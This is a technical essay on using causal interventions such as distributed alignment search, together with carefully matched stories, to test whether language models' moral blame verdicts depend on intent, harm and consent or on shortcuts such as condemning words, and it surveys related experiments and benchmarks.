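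The score also depends only on the causal model's answers, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Two formulas that give the same answers after every swap get the same score. Ratings from 0 to 3 therefore can't test the most doubtful part of the blame formula, the term 0.2 I H. Without it, the intentional poisoning would get 0.7 instead of 0.9, which is still the highest value, and all the ratings could stay the same. Testing the term would require a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, on which an intent swap could raise blame by more when the co-worker gets hurt than when she doesn't.

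Muratore and Mathis do without a full causal model. The investigator lists the possible answers and states a rule for which one a swap should produce, then takes the expected answer from the unaltered network. On a standard benchmark, this did about as well as a method trained on answers from a full causal model. Something similar could help with moral verdicts. After the intent swap, an experimenter could expect whatever rating the same network gives the intentional poisoning, instead of a 3. A network that had a variable for intent but weighed it differently from people could pass this test and fail the one based on human blame.

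### A factor spread over many neurons

This assumes that the experimenter knows which part of the hidden state to copy, but a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and any group of them could encode intent. Intent may also have no neurons to itself, because networks often store several things in overlapping sets of neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that has just two hidden neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. The neurons mix the inputs:

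n₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

n₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network answers "true" if n₁ + n₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying only the first input should make the base behave like (1, 1) and give "true". Copying the first neuron doesn't achieve this, because its source value of 0.60 plus the second neuron's base value of 0.94 is 1.54, which is too low. Copying the second neuron instead also fails, because −0.34 + 1.28 is only 0.94. One might conclude that the network has no separate variable for the first input.

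The network does represent x₁, but in a combination of the two neurons, since 0.94 n₁ + 0.34 n₂ always equals x₁. If the experimenter copies the value of that combination and leaves the perpendicular one unchanged, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". With the coordinates rotated by 20 degrees in this way, the test that failed before succeeds perfectly.

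In a hidden state with thousands of numbers, nobody can guess the rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose in the 2023 paper, learns it. The method looks for a subspace, meaning a small set of directions in the space of hidden states, and swaps only the component of the state that lies in it:

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b).

Here h_b and h_s are the hidden states of the base and source, and P keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. If the subspace is a single direction a of length 1, this becomes

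h_new = h_b + (a · h_s − a · h_b) a.

The second formula looks like steering, which also adds a multiple of a direction, but in a swap the source prompt determines the amount, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses it. If the two stories already have the same value along a, the swap changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues (2025) also point out that steering can control a network through a component that has the same value for every real prompt and so plays no part in how the network distinguishes prompts. Swapping such a component would have no effect.

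To learn the subspace, researchers freeze both the network and the causal model, so that only the rotation can change. For each training pair, they work out the answer y* that the causal model gives after the swap, perform the swap in the network, and check the probability p that the network now gives to y*. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(y* | b ← s).

In the swap from the attempt into the accident, y* is 3. If the network gives 3 a probability of 0.25, that pair adds 1.39 to the sum; at 0.9, it adds 0.11. The researchers still have to choose the layer, the token and the number of directions, usually by trying several. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of directions.

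Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network they had trained on a puzzle from psychology. The network receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious causal model checks each pair and then compares the results. DAS found an alignment for this model with an accuracy of 100%, where chance is 50%. The best alignment with whole neurons reached 73%. They also tested a causal model that stores only the first object's identity and leaves all the comparing to the final step. It gives the same answers to every puzzle, but its accuracy on swaps never exceeded 55%. The two hypotheses about moral verdicts need to be compared in the same way, since both fit the answers.

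A second experiment shows that a perfect score can mislead about what a subspace contains. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "in a car" follows from "in a taxi". In BERT, an older language model, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word implies the other. But a further rotation split it into two parts that recorded the two words separately, without the relation between them having been computed yet. The equality network passed the same check, because no rotation could recover the individual objects from its state for "these two match". An apparent subspace for Grace's intent might similarly contain separate records of "thinks" and "toxic".

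The causal model under test can describe a crude method. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes using DAS to check whether separate rough cues affect models' answers to quantity comparisons. A crude rule about condemning words can likewise be tested as a rival to the blame formula.

### Why the test needs new stories

DAS searches so many directions that it could find one that happens to give the right answers on its training pairs. A single direction in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, and the coffee story has only 64 pairs for each factor. Geiger and colleagues measured this risk by running DAS on an untrained network that answered at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy of swaps when the network was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, even though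 the network had learned no variable for DAS to find.

Researchers therefore test a subspace on pairs they didn't use to find it. Comparing it with a baseline also helps. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares each learned subspace with five random ones of the same size on the same held-out pairs.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) also checked whether a swap changes only the intended feature. They looked for a single direction that carries grammatical number, so that swapping it makes a model continue "The man near the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". They evaluated it on 100 new minimal pairs. They then tried the same swap with unrelated words as the possible answers, such as "dog" and "run", and on sentences that tested other points of grammar.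 The swap had much weaker effects there, as it should if the direction is specific to number. Likewise, swapping a direction for Grace's intent should not change the model's answer to who poured the coffee.

The search can also fail, which makes its successes more credible. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the digit carried from one column of a calculation to the next. The researchers used 1,024 training pairs and Boundless DAS, which set the subspace to about half the size of the hidden state. On 64 held-out problems, swapping this subspace produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. Results were nearly as poor on the pairs used to choose the settings, so the problem wasn't just a failure to generalize.

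To test a direction for moral verdicts, it is better to learn it from some stories and try it on others, such as Jenny welding metal in a sculpture class. New pairs from the same story are not enough because every coffee story contains Grace, a container and a label, so a direction that tracks the word on the label would work on all of them.

### A success with characters' beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used swaps to study how language models keep track of what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a certain container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. Only three of 15 models got more than 80% right both with and without added sentences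 about who could see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers ran each swap experiment on 80 cases, using stories that the model answered correctly without a swap.

Their causal model relies on order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are the first character, container and drink, and Carla, the cup and coffee are the second. Alongside each drink, the causal model stores the positions of the character and container that go with it. When the question asks about Carla and the cup, it proceeds like this:

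Carla, cup → second character, second container → second drink → "coffee"

The model makes two lookups, which Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. The first determines which drink goes with Carla and the cup, and the second retrieves what that drink is.

The test of the final lookup used a base prompt whose answer was coffee, the second drink in its story. The source prompt had the same question, but its story introduced Carla and her cup first and used different drinks, so the answer was tea, the first drink. The hidden state at the last token, a colon in both prompts, was then copied from the source run into the base run. If that state contains the answer itself, the base's answer should change to tea. If it contains only the position "first drink", the network should look up the first drink in the *base* story and answer beer, which is not the right answer to either prompt.

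In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, swaps between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced beer, while swaps after layer 56 produced tea in all 80 cases. The network apparently first represents a position, then converts it into a drink somewhere between layers 52 and 56. Ordinary patching would have found that the last token matters at both depths, but only the causal model explains why the earlier swaps produced "beer".

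Another swap tested how the network links drinks to characters. The source was the same story with its two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the hidden state at "beer" with the state at "beer" in the source, and did the same for "coffee". Since the words were identical, a changed answer could not come from copying a different drink's name. The answer switched to the other drink, most reliably when the swap was made in layers 33 to 38, which would be expected if those states record who comes first.

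The causal model also predicts when a swap should fail to change the answer. If the experimenter changes the positions recorded at the names of the characters and containers, both the stored links and the question change together, because both draw on those positions, and the lookup still finds the right drink. If the experimenter also freezes the hidden states at the drinks, the links stay as they were and the lookup should find the wrong drink. In the experiments, the answer switched only when these states were frozen, in layers 20 to 34.

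Other stories included a sentence stating whether one character could see what the other was doing. When the researchers copied that sentence's hidden states from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink in her cup. Copying the sentence's states worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying the states of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when the researchers copied both sets of states at once, which suggests that the network was matching information in one against information in the other.

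A whole hidden state encodes much more than a position, so Prakash and colleagues repeated swaps on smaller subspaces in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They used a method related to DAS that learns which of a fixed set of perpendicular directions to swap. They calculated these directions from 500 hidden states, then trained the method on 80 examples and validated it on another 80. The swap follows the same formula as in DAS. In the test of the final lookup, swapping subspaces gave the same result as swapping whole states. For the other two models, they had only enough computing power to swap whole states, and they found the same pattern.

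Some of the swaps were also tried on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories. The position and the answer appeared in similar layers to those found with the original stories, but in clearly different subspaces. This complicates the advice to test on new stories. If a direction for intent learned from the coffee story fails on Jenny's welding, the network may still use intent in both stories but store it in different directions.

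### From belief to blame

Grace's story also depends on what someone believes a container holds, so experimenters could adapt these swaps to it fairly easily. But evidence that a model tracks beliefs would not show that it uses intent in its moral verdicts.

In the restaurant stories, a character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, so the right answer is never a false belief. But Grace is mistaken about the powder in two of the four versions of her story, the accident and the attempt, which are the two that separate intent from harm. BigToM includes false beliefs, but Prakash and colleagues describe their results on it as preliminary.

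The moral verdict is also a different kind of answer from "beer", which the network only has to find in the story. No word in the coffee story gives the verdict, so the network would have to infer what Grace meant to do from her belief about the powder, then combine that with what happened and whether her co-worker had agreed. The belief-tracking experiments cover only the start of that process.

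The lookup of a belief depends on a question that names a character and a container. "How much blame does Grace deserve?" names no container and does not ask what anyone believes. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether a moral question triggers the same lookup.

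## Which swaps would separate blame reasoning from a shortcut?

A swap can test whether a model reasons about blame only if blame reasoning and shortcuts predict different verdicts. Many swaps don't meet this condition, including some that look like obvious tests. The design below selects swaps that do. Its verdicts are predictions derived from the illustrative blame formula, not experimental results.

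If a model gives only a yes-or-no verdict, formula values above 0.4 count as "blameworthy". By this standard, Grace is blameworthy if she meant to poison a co-worker who hadn't agreed to it, whether or not she succeeded. She is not blameworthy in the other six versions.

### From a failed attempt into an accident

Swapping the intent from the attempted poisoning (0.5) into the accidental one (0.2) separates three accounts. The formula predicts a verdict of 0.9. If the copied part held the finished verdict on the attempt, the result would be only 0.5. If the network's verdict depends only on the outcome, it should stay at 0.2, because the co-worker dies both before and after the swap.

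This swap would be uninformative with a yes-or-no verdict, because 0.9 and 0.5 both count as blameworthy. The same is true of every intent swap among the four versions without consent. In those versions, Grace is blameworthy exactly when she intends harm, so a part of the network that held the verdict would behave just like one that held intent.

Graded ratings avoid the problem as long as the model rates the failed attempt below the top of the scale. Otherwise, its rating can't rise when the co-worker dies. The experimenter should therefore check that the model rates the intentional poisoning clearly above the failed attempt in the unaltered stories.

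### From a piercing with consent into an accident

Once stories include consent, the verdict no longer follows from intent alone. In the source story, Omar has agreed to a piercing, and Nina, who works at the piercing studio, intentionally puts a needle through his earlobe. I, H and C are all 1, so blame is 0. In the base story, Omar has declined a piercing, and Nina accidentally puts the needle through his earlobe while trying to move it past his head. Only H is 1, so blame is 0.2, and Nina isn't blameworthy in either story.

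If the experimenter copies only intent from the source into the base, Nina deliberately pierces the ear of a man who has declined. Blame rises to 0.9, even though both original stories are innocent.

Verdict transfer can't explain that result, because the verdict on the source is "not blameworthy" and copying it would leave the base not blameworthy too. A general sense that something bad is happening can't explain it either. The source is the more pleasant story, since a customer gets the piercing he asked for, so copying its overall badness should make the verdict milder. In the poisoning swap, by contrast, swapping a part of the model that tracked only badness might well have raised the blame.

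The piercing swap would also show whether a part carries consent along with intent, because Omar's agreement would then be copied too and blame would be 0. But it can't show whether the part also carries harm, because the needle goes through the earlobe in both stories. The poisoning swap can, since copying the attempt's lack of harm would give 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the two swaps together test for both problems.

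If blame fails to rise in the piercing swap, the reason is harder to identify. The network might track malice instead of intent to bring about a particular effect, and the source story has no malice to copy because Nina wishes Omar no ill. The network would still be judging people by their mental states, but in a different way from the formula. Another source story could help, in which Omar has accepted the piercing but Nina dislikes him and hopes it hurts. If only that source raised the blame, the copied part would look more like malice.

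### What the rivals predict

The table gives the blame predicted after each swap by four accounts of what drives the verdict. The first is the blame formula. The second, the outcome-only rule, gives 0.9 if harm happened and 0 if it didn't. Under the third, verdict transfer, the copied part contains the finished verdict on the source story. The fourth, the negative-wording rule, condemns any story that contains a condemning word. In every row, the experimenter has put such a word in the base story but not in the source story.

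| Factor copied | Source | Base | Blame formula | Outcome only | Negative wording | Verdict transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Attempted poisoning (0.5) | Accidental poisoning (0.2) | 0.9 | No change | Falls | 0.5 |
| Intent | Intended piercing with consent (0) | Accidental piercing without consent (0.2) | 0.9 | No change | Falls | 0 |
| Harm | Intended piercing with consent (0) | No piercing, intent or consent (0) | 0.2 | 0.9 | Falls | 0 |
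| Consent | Accidental piercing without consent (0.2) | Intended piercing with consent (0) | 0.9 | No change | Falls | 0.2 |

The consent swap copies the *lack* of consent. Copying Omar's agreement into another story would be a poor test. The formula gives 0 to every story with consent, so the altered story would get 0 whether the swap copied his consent or the source story's finished verdict.

Harm is the hardest factor to test. The formula and the outcome-only rule both predict more blame when harm occurs, so the experimenter has to tell them apart by how much it rises. An accidental piercing should bring a little blame under the formula, but as much as a deliberate one under the outcome-only rule. A yes-or-no verdict wouldn't show the small increase the formula predicts, because harm by itself never moves blame across the 0.4 threshold.

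The position of the condemning word matters just as much. If it appeared in the source but not in the base, both the wording rule and the formula would predict a rise in every row. Stories in which a villain acts "maliciously" have this flaw. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rival, the vocabulary-trap hypothesis, which holds that incidental wording can change a verdict by activating features associated with the words, even when the moral content stays the same. The study only observes the model's activity and leaves the causal question to experiments that intervene.

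### Writing the stories

One template can produce all eight versions of the piercing story:

> Omar has [accepted / declined] a piercing. Nina moves a needle toward his head, meaning it to go [through / past] his earlobe. It goes [through / past] his earlobe.

The first choice sets consent, the second intent and the third harm. The factors are crossed, meaning every combination makes sense, and no combination contains a word of praise or condemnation. Intent and harm use the same two words, "through" and "past". The failed attempt and the accident both contain each word once, so a rule that only counted alarming words couldn't tell them apart.

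The versions need equal numbers of tokens, because a swap copies a hidden state from a position in one prompt to the same position in another. If one story is a token longer, the state at a comma may replace the state at "needle". Liga and colleagues wrote their moral phrases so that both versions in each pair had the same number of tokens in all 14 models they studied. They also left out any word that counted as an answer. The piercing template likewise uses "accepted" and "declined" instead of "yes" and "no", which might be the possible verdicts.

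The word "morally" in the question can itself be a cue, so Liga and colleagues tested each phrase with and without it. Without it, the sentence ends in "is" and can continue in many ways that express no judgment. They therefore opened the prompt with two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the probability of an evaluative next word from 2–16% to 31–63%.

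A paraphrase can convey Nina's intent without the words "meaning it to go through", for example by describing how she lines the needle up with a dot on the earlobe. The experimenter should use some phrasings to find the part of the model that carries intent, then test it on others. An apparent variable for intent might only record the word "through", and only a story without that word would reveal this. Geiger and colleagues similarly traced a seeming variable for word implication to records of separate words.

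To test whether a model reacts to a loaded word, the studio radio could be playing a song called "Cruel Hands" or "Clever Hands". The title has no bearing on what Nina did, so each one should appear equally often with every combination of intent, harm and consent, which doubles the number of versions to 16. Broader cues should be balanced in the same way. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists several that could plausibly affect a verdict, including self-condemning language and framing someone as a victim. For example, Omar could complain bitterly about a piercing he had accepted, or shrug off one he had declined.

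**Checking with people.** A writer's labels may not match what readers take from a story. Liga and colleagues had 242 pairs rated by five people who didn't know the intended categories. They kept the 227 pairs for which at least four of the five agreed with the intended labels and the ratings of moral relevance met a fixed limit. For the blame stories, readers should separately rate intent, harm, consent and how careless Nina seems. The formula has no variable for negligence, so she should seem about equally careful in every version.

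### Where in the story to swap

Replacing the hidden state at the word "past" with the state at "through" in the early layers would have the same effect as editing the text. The model would then process a different story, and a correct verdict would show nothing about how the model reached it. Prakash and colleagues avoided this in their main tests by copying states between identical tokens. The experimenter could do the same here with the period at the end of a sentence, which is the same token in every version.

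Sentence order can also help isolate a factor, since hidden states hold nothing from later text. If the story gives Nina's intent first, the hidden state at the period ending that sentence can't hold anything about the harm or Omar's consent. Swapping that whole state would change intent without changing the other two factors.

But the model may never use what it stores at that period. If its attention heads attend directly to the word "through" when it processes the question, the swap would have no effect. The experimenter would also have to try later positions, where the factors may be mixed together and separable only by swapping a subspace.

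Trying every position, layer and factor with distributed alignment search takes a lot of computing time. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) propose narrowing the search first. They record how a swap at each candidate location changes the network's answers across many pairs of prompts, do the same for each variable in the causal model, and then match locations to variables with similar effects. On multiple-choice questions with a model of about 2 billion parameters, searching only these locations was nearly as accurate as a full search and took about a twentieth of the time.

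### Existing stories that could be adapted

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects 62 stories about moral permissibility from four cognitive science papers, with experts marking which factors each story contains. The original researchers wrote the stories carefully, often changing just a few words between versions. But for 29 of the 62, only between 40% and 60% of the 25 people who judged each story answered yes. Those stories are useful for studying disagreement but less suited to a swap test, which needs clear verdicts to predict.

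Language models can generate more test items. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 fill in a causal template. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park, so residents can't use it for a while. The versions of each scenario vary whether the harm is a means to the goal or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting. There are 50 scenarios with eight versions each, for a total of 400 items.

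They found that severe harm can overshadow the other factors, so they used only mild harms in their main experiment. This is another reason to write blame stories about a pierced ear rather than a fatal poisoning. Participants also inferred intent from whether the harm was avoidable, which the story labels alone would not have shown. Making the harm avoidable raised ratings of intent by 0.33, whereas making it a means instead of a side effect, the feature meant to convey intent, raised them by 0.19.

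Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger generator in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. It independently varies whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. Each of the 84,240 samples comes with a file recording the true value of every factor. However, a language model rewrites the descriptions to make them more fluent, which would change their length and might add loaded words, so the templates from before the rewriting would be more useful for swaps.

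Another possible source is Yu and colleagues' 11 story templates, which leave out labels such as "intentionally" and vary the names and phrasing. Their variable for intention needs relabeling, because it records whether someone acted deliberately, not whether they meant to cause the outcome. In their example of an artillery exercise, a general deliberately orders a strike without knowing that workers are in one of the target buildings, so he doesn't intend to injure anyone.

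None of these four collections varies the affected person's consent as a separate factor, so the swaps that best separate blame reasoning from a shortcut need new stories. Prakash and colleagues had a similar problem when studying beliefs. They wrote their own dataset because existing ones were designed to test answers and lacked matched pairs for causal analysis.

### Controls

Two accident stories told in different words involve the same intent, so copying the supposed intent from one to the other should not change the verdict. One of the stories should mention the song "Cruel Hands", so that this control also tests for sensitivity to condemning words.

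Swapping a random subspace of the same size should have little effect, but in Llama-3.1-8B this control is too easy to beat. Along a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, two hidden states typically differ by only about 1/64 of the distance between them (the square root of 4,096 is 64). A random swap would therefore barely alter the state, while a learned one might alter it a lot. Yu and colleagues dealt with this in their steering experiments by making the random changes as large as the real ones. They also used directions from probes trained on shuffled labels. Both methods would also work for swaps.

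*CausalGym* (2024) describes a control for directions that fit by luck, in which the search has to make the model produce unrelated words, such as "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. The method's selectivity is the difference between its results on the real answers and on the unrelated ones. If a search could make Nina's intent control "dog" and "give" almost as well as it controlled blame, its success with blame would mean little.

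The stories could also vary an irrelevant factor, such as the color of Nina's shirt. The experimenter would search for a subspace that carries the color and check that swapping it doesn't change the blame judgment. A pilot by Liga and colleagues shows why the question and the possible answers must stay the same. They copied the outputs of attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average effect. It was 2.25 times as large on moral prompts as on neutral prompts with different endings and answer words, but only 1.03 times as large as on non-moral judgments that shared the moral prompts' ending and answer words.

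Swapping the entire hidden state gives a baseline for swapping only the learned subspace. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, makes this comparison on multiple-choice questions, where a model might first work out the position of the right choice and then look up its letter. If the source and base prompts differ in both the position and the letters, copying the position should produce a different answer from copying the letter. In Llama-3.1, swapping the whole state at the best layer transferred the letter every time, but the position only 68% of the time. Swapping a subspace found by distributed alignment search raised the figure for position to 91%. In a moral prompt, intent would correspond to the position and the finished verdict to the letter.

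### Reading the other factors after a swap

The verdict alone can't show whether a swap changed only one factor. Because the swap takes place inside the story, the experimenter can follow the altered story with other questions. After the intent swap into the accidental piercing, the answers should be:

| Question | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Did Nina mean the needle to go through the earlobe? | No | Yes |
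| Did it go through? | Yes | Yes |
| Had Omar accepted a piercing? | No | No |
| Who was holding the needle? | Nina | Nina |

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, score swaps of facts about cities in this way. Copying the continent from Tokyo into Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia, but people in Paris should still speak French. The first result counts toward a score called Cause, and the second toward a score called Isolate. They combine the two:

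Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolate).

A part that does nothing gets 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolate, while a part that transfers everything gets 1 for Cause and 0 for Isolate, so both get 0.5 overall.

Huang and colleagues point out that a model may not keep two attributes fully apart. No subspace could then separate them, so even a good method could get a low Isolate score. In moral stories, harm affects people's judgments of intent (the Knobe effect), so the model's answer about Nina's intent might also shift a little after a harm swap. The experimenter can compare that shift with the one produced by editing the harm in the text instead.

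### Scoring the swaps

Suppose the model's unaltered yes-or-no verdicts all match the formula, and the experimenter copies the part thought to hold intent from source to base in all 64 combinations of the two. The table shows what share of the resulting verdicts would match the formula's prediction, depending on what the copied part actually holds.

| The copied part holds | All 64 swaps | The 16 that should change the verdict | The 4 decisive swaps |
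|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing relevant | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| The finished verdict | 75% | 75% | 0% |

As with the ratings from 0 to 3, a part that does nothing scores 75%, and it can score higher than a part that carries intent. For example, an imperfect intent subspace that produced the right verdict in 10 of the 16 swaps that should change it and in 36 of the 48 that shouldn't would score 46 out of 64, or 72%. It is fairer to calculate the accuracy for each kind of swap and average the two, which gives the imperfect subspace about 69% and the part that does nothing 50%.

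*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls a pair of prompts impactful if the causal model predicts that the swap will change the answer. Counting only impactful pairs is enough to expose a part that does nothing. It isn't strict enough for moral verdicts, because a part that holds the finished verdict still gets 12 of the 16 impactful pairs right. That part fails only on the four decisive swaps, where the source prompt has intent and consent, the base prompt has neither, and either prompt may or may not include harm. Copying from the intended piercing into the accident is one of these four.

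A yes-or-no verdict depends only on intent and consent, so a part of the model that held both would get the same scores as the finished verdict. Failing the decisive swaps therefore doesn't prove that the model has no representation of intent. Graded ratings make more swaps useful. With the formula's exact values, 10 of the 64 swaps should produce a verdict that matches neither the base's nor the source's.

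Random sampling could easily miss the decisive swaps, which make up only one in 16 combinations. *MIB* warns about this problem in general, and for some tasks it balances swaps that should change the answer against swaps that shouldn't. An experimenter with 50 stories would have 200 decisive swaps, four per story. Swaps from the same story are likely to succeed or fail together, so the result would be less precise than one from 200 independent swaps.

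Success rates for each condition are more informative than any average. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small model to answer "true" if two conditions both held or if a third one did. They searched for where the model represents its final answer and found a promising location partway through the network, where 78% of swaps worked. The successes came mostly from inputs where the first two conditions didn't both hold. The answer on those inputs depends only on the third condition, so a feature that tracked only that condition could be mistaken for one that tracked the whole answer. Similarly, in stories without consent, a feature that tracks the verdict can be mistaken for one that tracks intent.

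The stories used for the final score must be new. Chang and colleagues divide their pairs into three sets, one each for finding locations, choosing settings and computing the final score. Moral stories should be divided by scenario, as in the vignette experiments of Yu and colleagues, who trained probes on seven types of scenario and tested them on the eighth. For example, stories about piercings could be used to find the intent subspace, and stories about poisoned coffee to test it.

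Researchers usually discard prompts that the model gets wrong before any swap, so that they study how it succeeds. In this experiment, that could hide the shortcut. A model that relies on condemning words will give the wrong verdict on the stories where those words conflict with the intent, harm and consent described. Discarding those stories would leave only the ones where the shortcut works. The experimenter should report how many conflicting stories the model got wrong before any swaps, and count a high number as evidence for the shortcut.

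## Do models' answers follow the factors or the wording around them?

A swap test assumes that a model's verdicts respond to intent, harm and consent. If a model blames Nina just as much for piercing Omar's ear by accident as for doing it on purpose, swapping her intent between stories should not change the verdict. Researchers can check whether verdicts respond to these factors by editing the story and asking again. They don't need access to hidden states, so they can test commercial models too.

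If editing one of the factors doesn't change a model's verdict, this suggests that the model ignores that factor. A change in verdict after any other edit suggests that the model is using a shortcut, but few real edits change only one thing. If a rewritten story mentions that Omar once got Nina into trouble with her boss, for example, readers learn something about her possible motives, so a new verdict may be sensible.

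### Intent and harm

Early studies disagreed about whether models judge harm differently when it is a means to the agent's goal rather than a side effect, which is the distinction closest to intent. Using the permissibility stories in *MoCa*, Nie and colleagues subtracted the average rate of "yes" answers in stories where harm was a means from the average where it was a side effect. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect, but none of the 2023 models clearly showed this pattern. Other factors had clearer effects on some models. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, like people, judged harm less acceptable when it was inflicted by personal force, and these two and Claude were much more likely than the other models to accept harm that would have happened anyway.

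A year later, Fränken and colleagues got a different result. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both rated an act as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means to an end or when the agent could have avoided it. Like people, both models also tended to rate acts that seemed more intentional as less permissible, although the correlation was weaker in the models.

Both studies tested GPT-4, so differences between their stories may explain much of the disagreement. Nie and colleagues averaged over stories that differed in many other ways, whereas Fränken and colleagues compared versions of the same scenario. But their versions contain a possible cue. In the park story, the sentence that makes the harm a means begins with "As a means to". Ethics textbooks often condemn treating people as a means, so a model could have learned to associate the phrase with wrongdoing without working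 out what causes what. The comparison with people also covered only 10 scenarios.

*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark that gives models an explicit order of priorities to apply, includes several dilemmas in which models are told to sacrifice one person to save five. Models followed this instruction more readily when it meant pulling a lever than in the transplant dilemma, where the agent has to harm the victim more directly. The death toll is the same in both, so something else must also affect their answers. But the two dilemmas also differ in physical contact, setting and vocabulary. Safety training teaches models to avoid text that resembles harm, and a model that only avoided descriptions of bodily injury could show the same gap.

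Changing the harm in a story can also change what a model infers about intent (the Knobe effect). *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that this effect is weak in models before fine-tuning and stronger afterwards. An edit meant to change only harm may therefore also change the inferred intent in a fine-tuned model, but not in the same model before fine-tuning.

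Models' answers also depend on what they are asked to judge. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compares models' and people's judgments of patients who engage in behavior that harms their health. The two groups gave similar ratings of patients' responsibility for the behavior itself. On responsibility for the disease, models without built-in reasoning gave lower ratings than people, while reasoning models stayed close to the human ratings. The models also tended not to act on their own judgments of responsibility. A model can therefore seem to use a factor in one kind of verdict and neglect it in another, so it is worth asking about responsibility and blame separately, as Yu and colleagues do in their benchmark of social attribution.

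The blame formula has no variable for negligence, but models do respond to it. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, the legal scholar Arbel (2025) repeated an experiment by Christopher Jaeger in which someone skips a precaution and an accident follows. In the stories, either 90% or 10% of people take the precaution, and it is either cheap or expensive. Each model played a described person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner, and judged each story in a new session with no memory of the others.

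On a 21-point scale, people rated the agent about 5.0 points more negligent for skipping a common precaution than an uncommon one. Skipping a cheap precaution instead of an expensive one added only 1.1 points, which could have been chance. On average, the models exaggerated both effects, with differences of 9.7 and 4.4 points. Six of the seven models gave more weight to what other people do than to cost, as Jaeger's participants did. But the models gave cost more relative weight, since what other people do had about 2.2 times as much effect as cost on their ratings, compared with 4.5 times for people.

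Arbel suggests the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter. Alternatively, people may care about cost too, but Jaeger's study may have been too small to detect it. Either way, models can rank factors as people do and still weigh them quite differently, which could be enough to fail a swap test based on human blame.

### Consent

Arbel also repeated one of Sommers's experiments on consent and lies. A customer buys a product mainly to earn reward points for a trip and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk says the product is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the product truthfully but lies about the points. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

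| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie mattered to the customer, according to people | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| The same, according to models | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| How far the customer consented, according to people | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| The same, according to models | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more, but also that it left more consent intact. Seven of the eight models showed the same pattern, and the eighth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated consent about equal in both versions.

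A model that judged consent by how bad the lie was would get this backwards, so a general sense of badness can't explain the result. Another simple rule could explain it, that the customer has consented if the product is what the clerk said it was. Arbel suggests that ordinary people reason in much this way, separating consent to the thing itself from consent to the terms. If so, a model that uses this rule is following the human benchmark, even though lawyers would object to the rule.

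Memory of training data is harder to rule out. Each session included only one of the lies, so no model could compare the two and guess what the experimenter wanted. Arbel also relies on differences between the two conditions instead of absolute ratings, which a model might have learned from legal texts. But Sommers published the original study in 2020, and a model that had learned its conclusion could favor it in every session.

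The difference in consent was also only about a third as large for the models as for people, and the models found roughly half as much consent overall. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models cautious about consent, but acknowledges that the experiment can't show this. Another of Arbel's experiments, in which a company tells a customer there are no fees but authorizes a $2.99 charge in the fine print, suggests that the caution isn't universal. The models' average rating for consent fell between those of lay people and legally trained people. All eight models rated a court's enforcing the fee as most likely, the customer's having consented to it lower, and the fee's fairness lowest, the same order as people.

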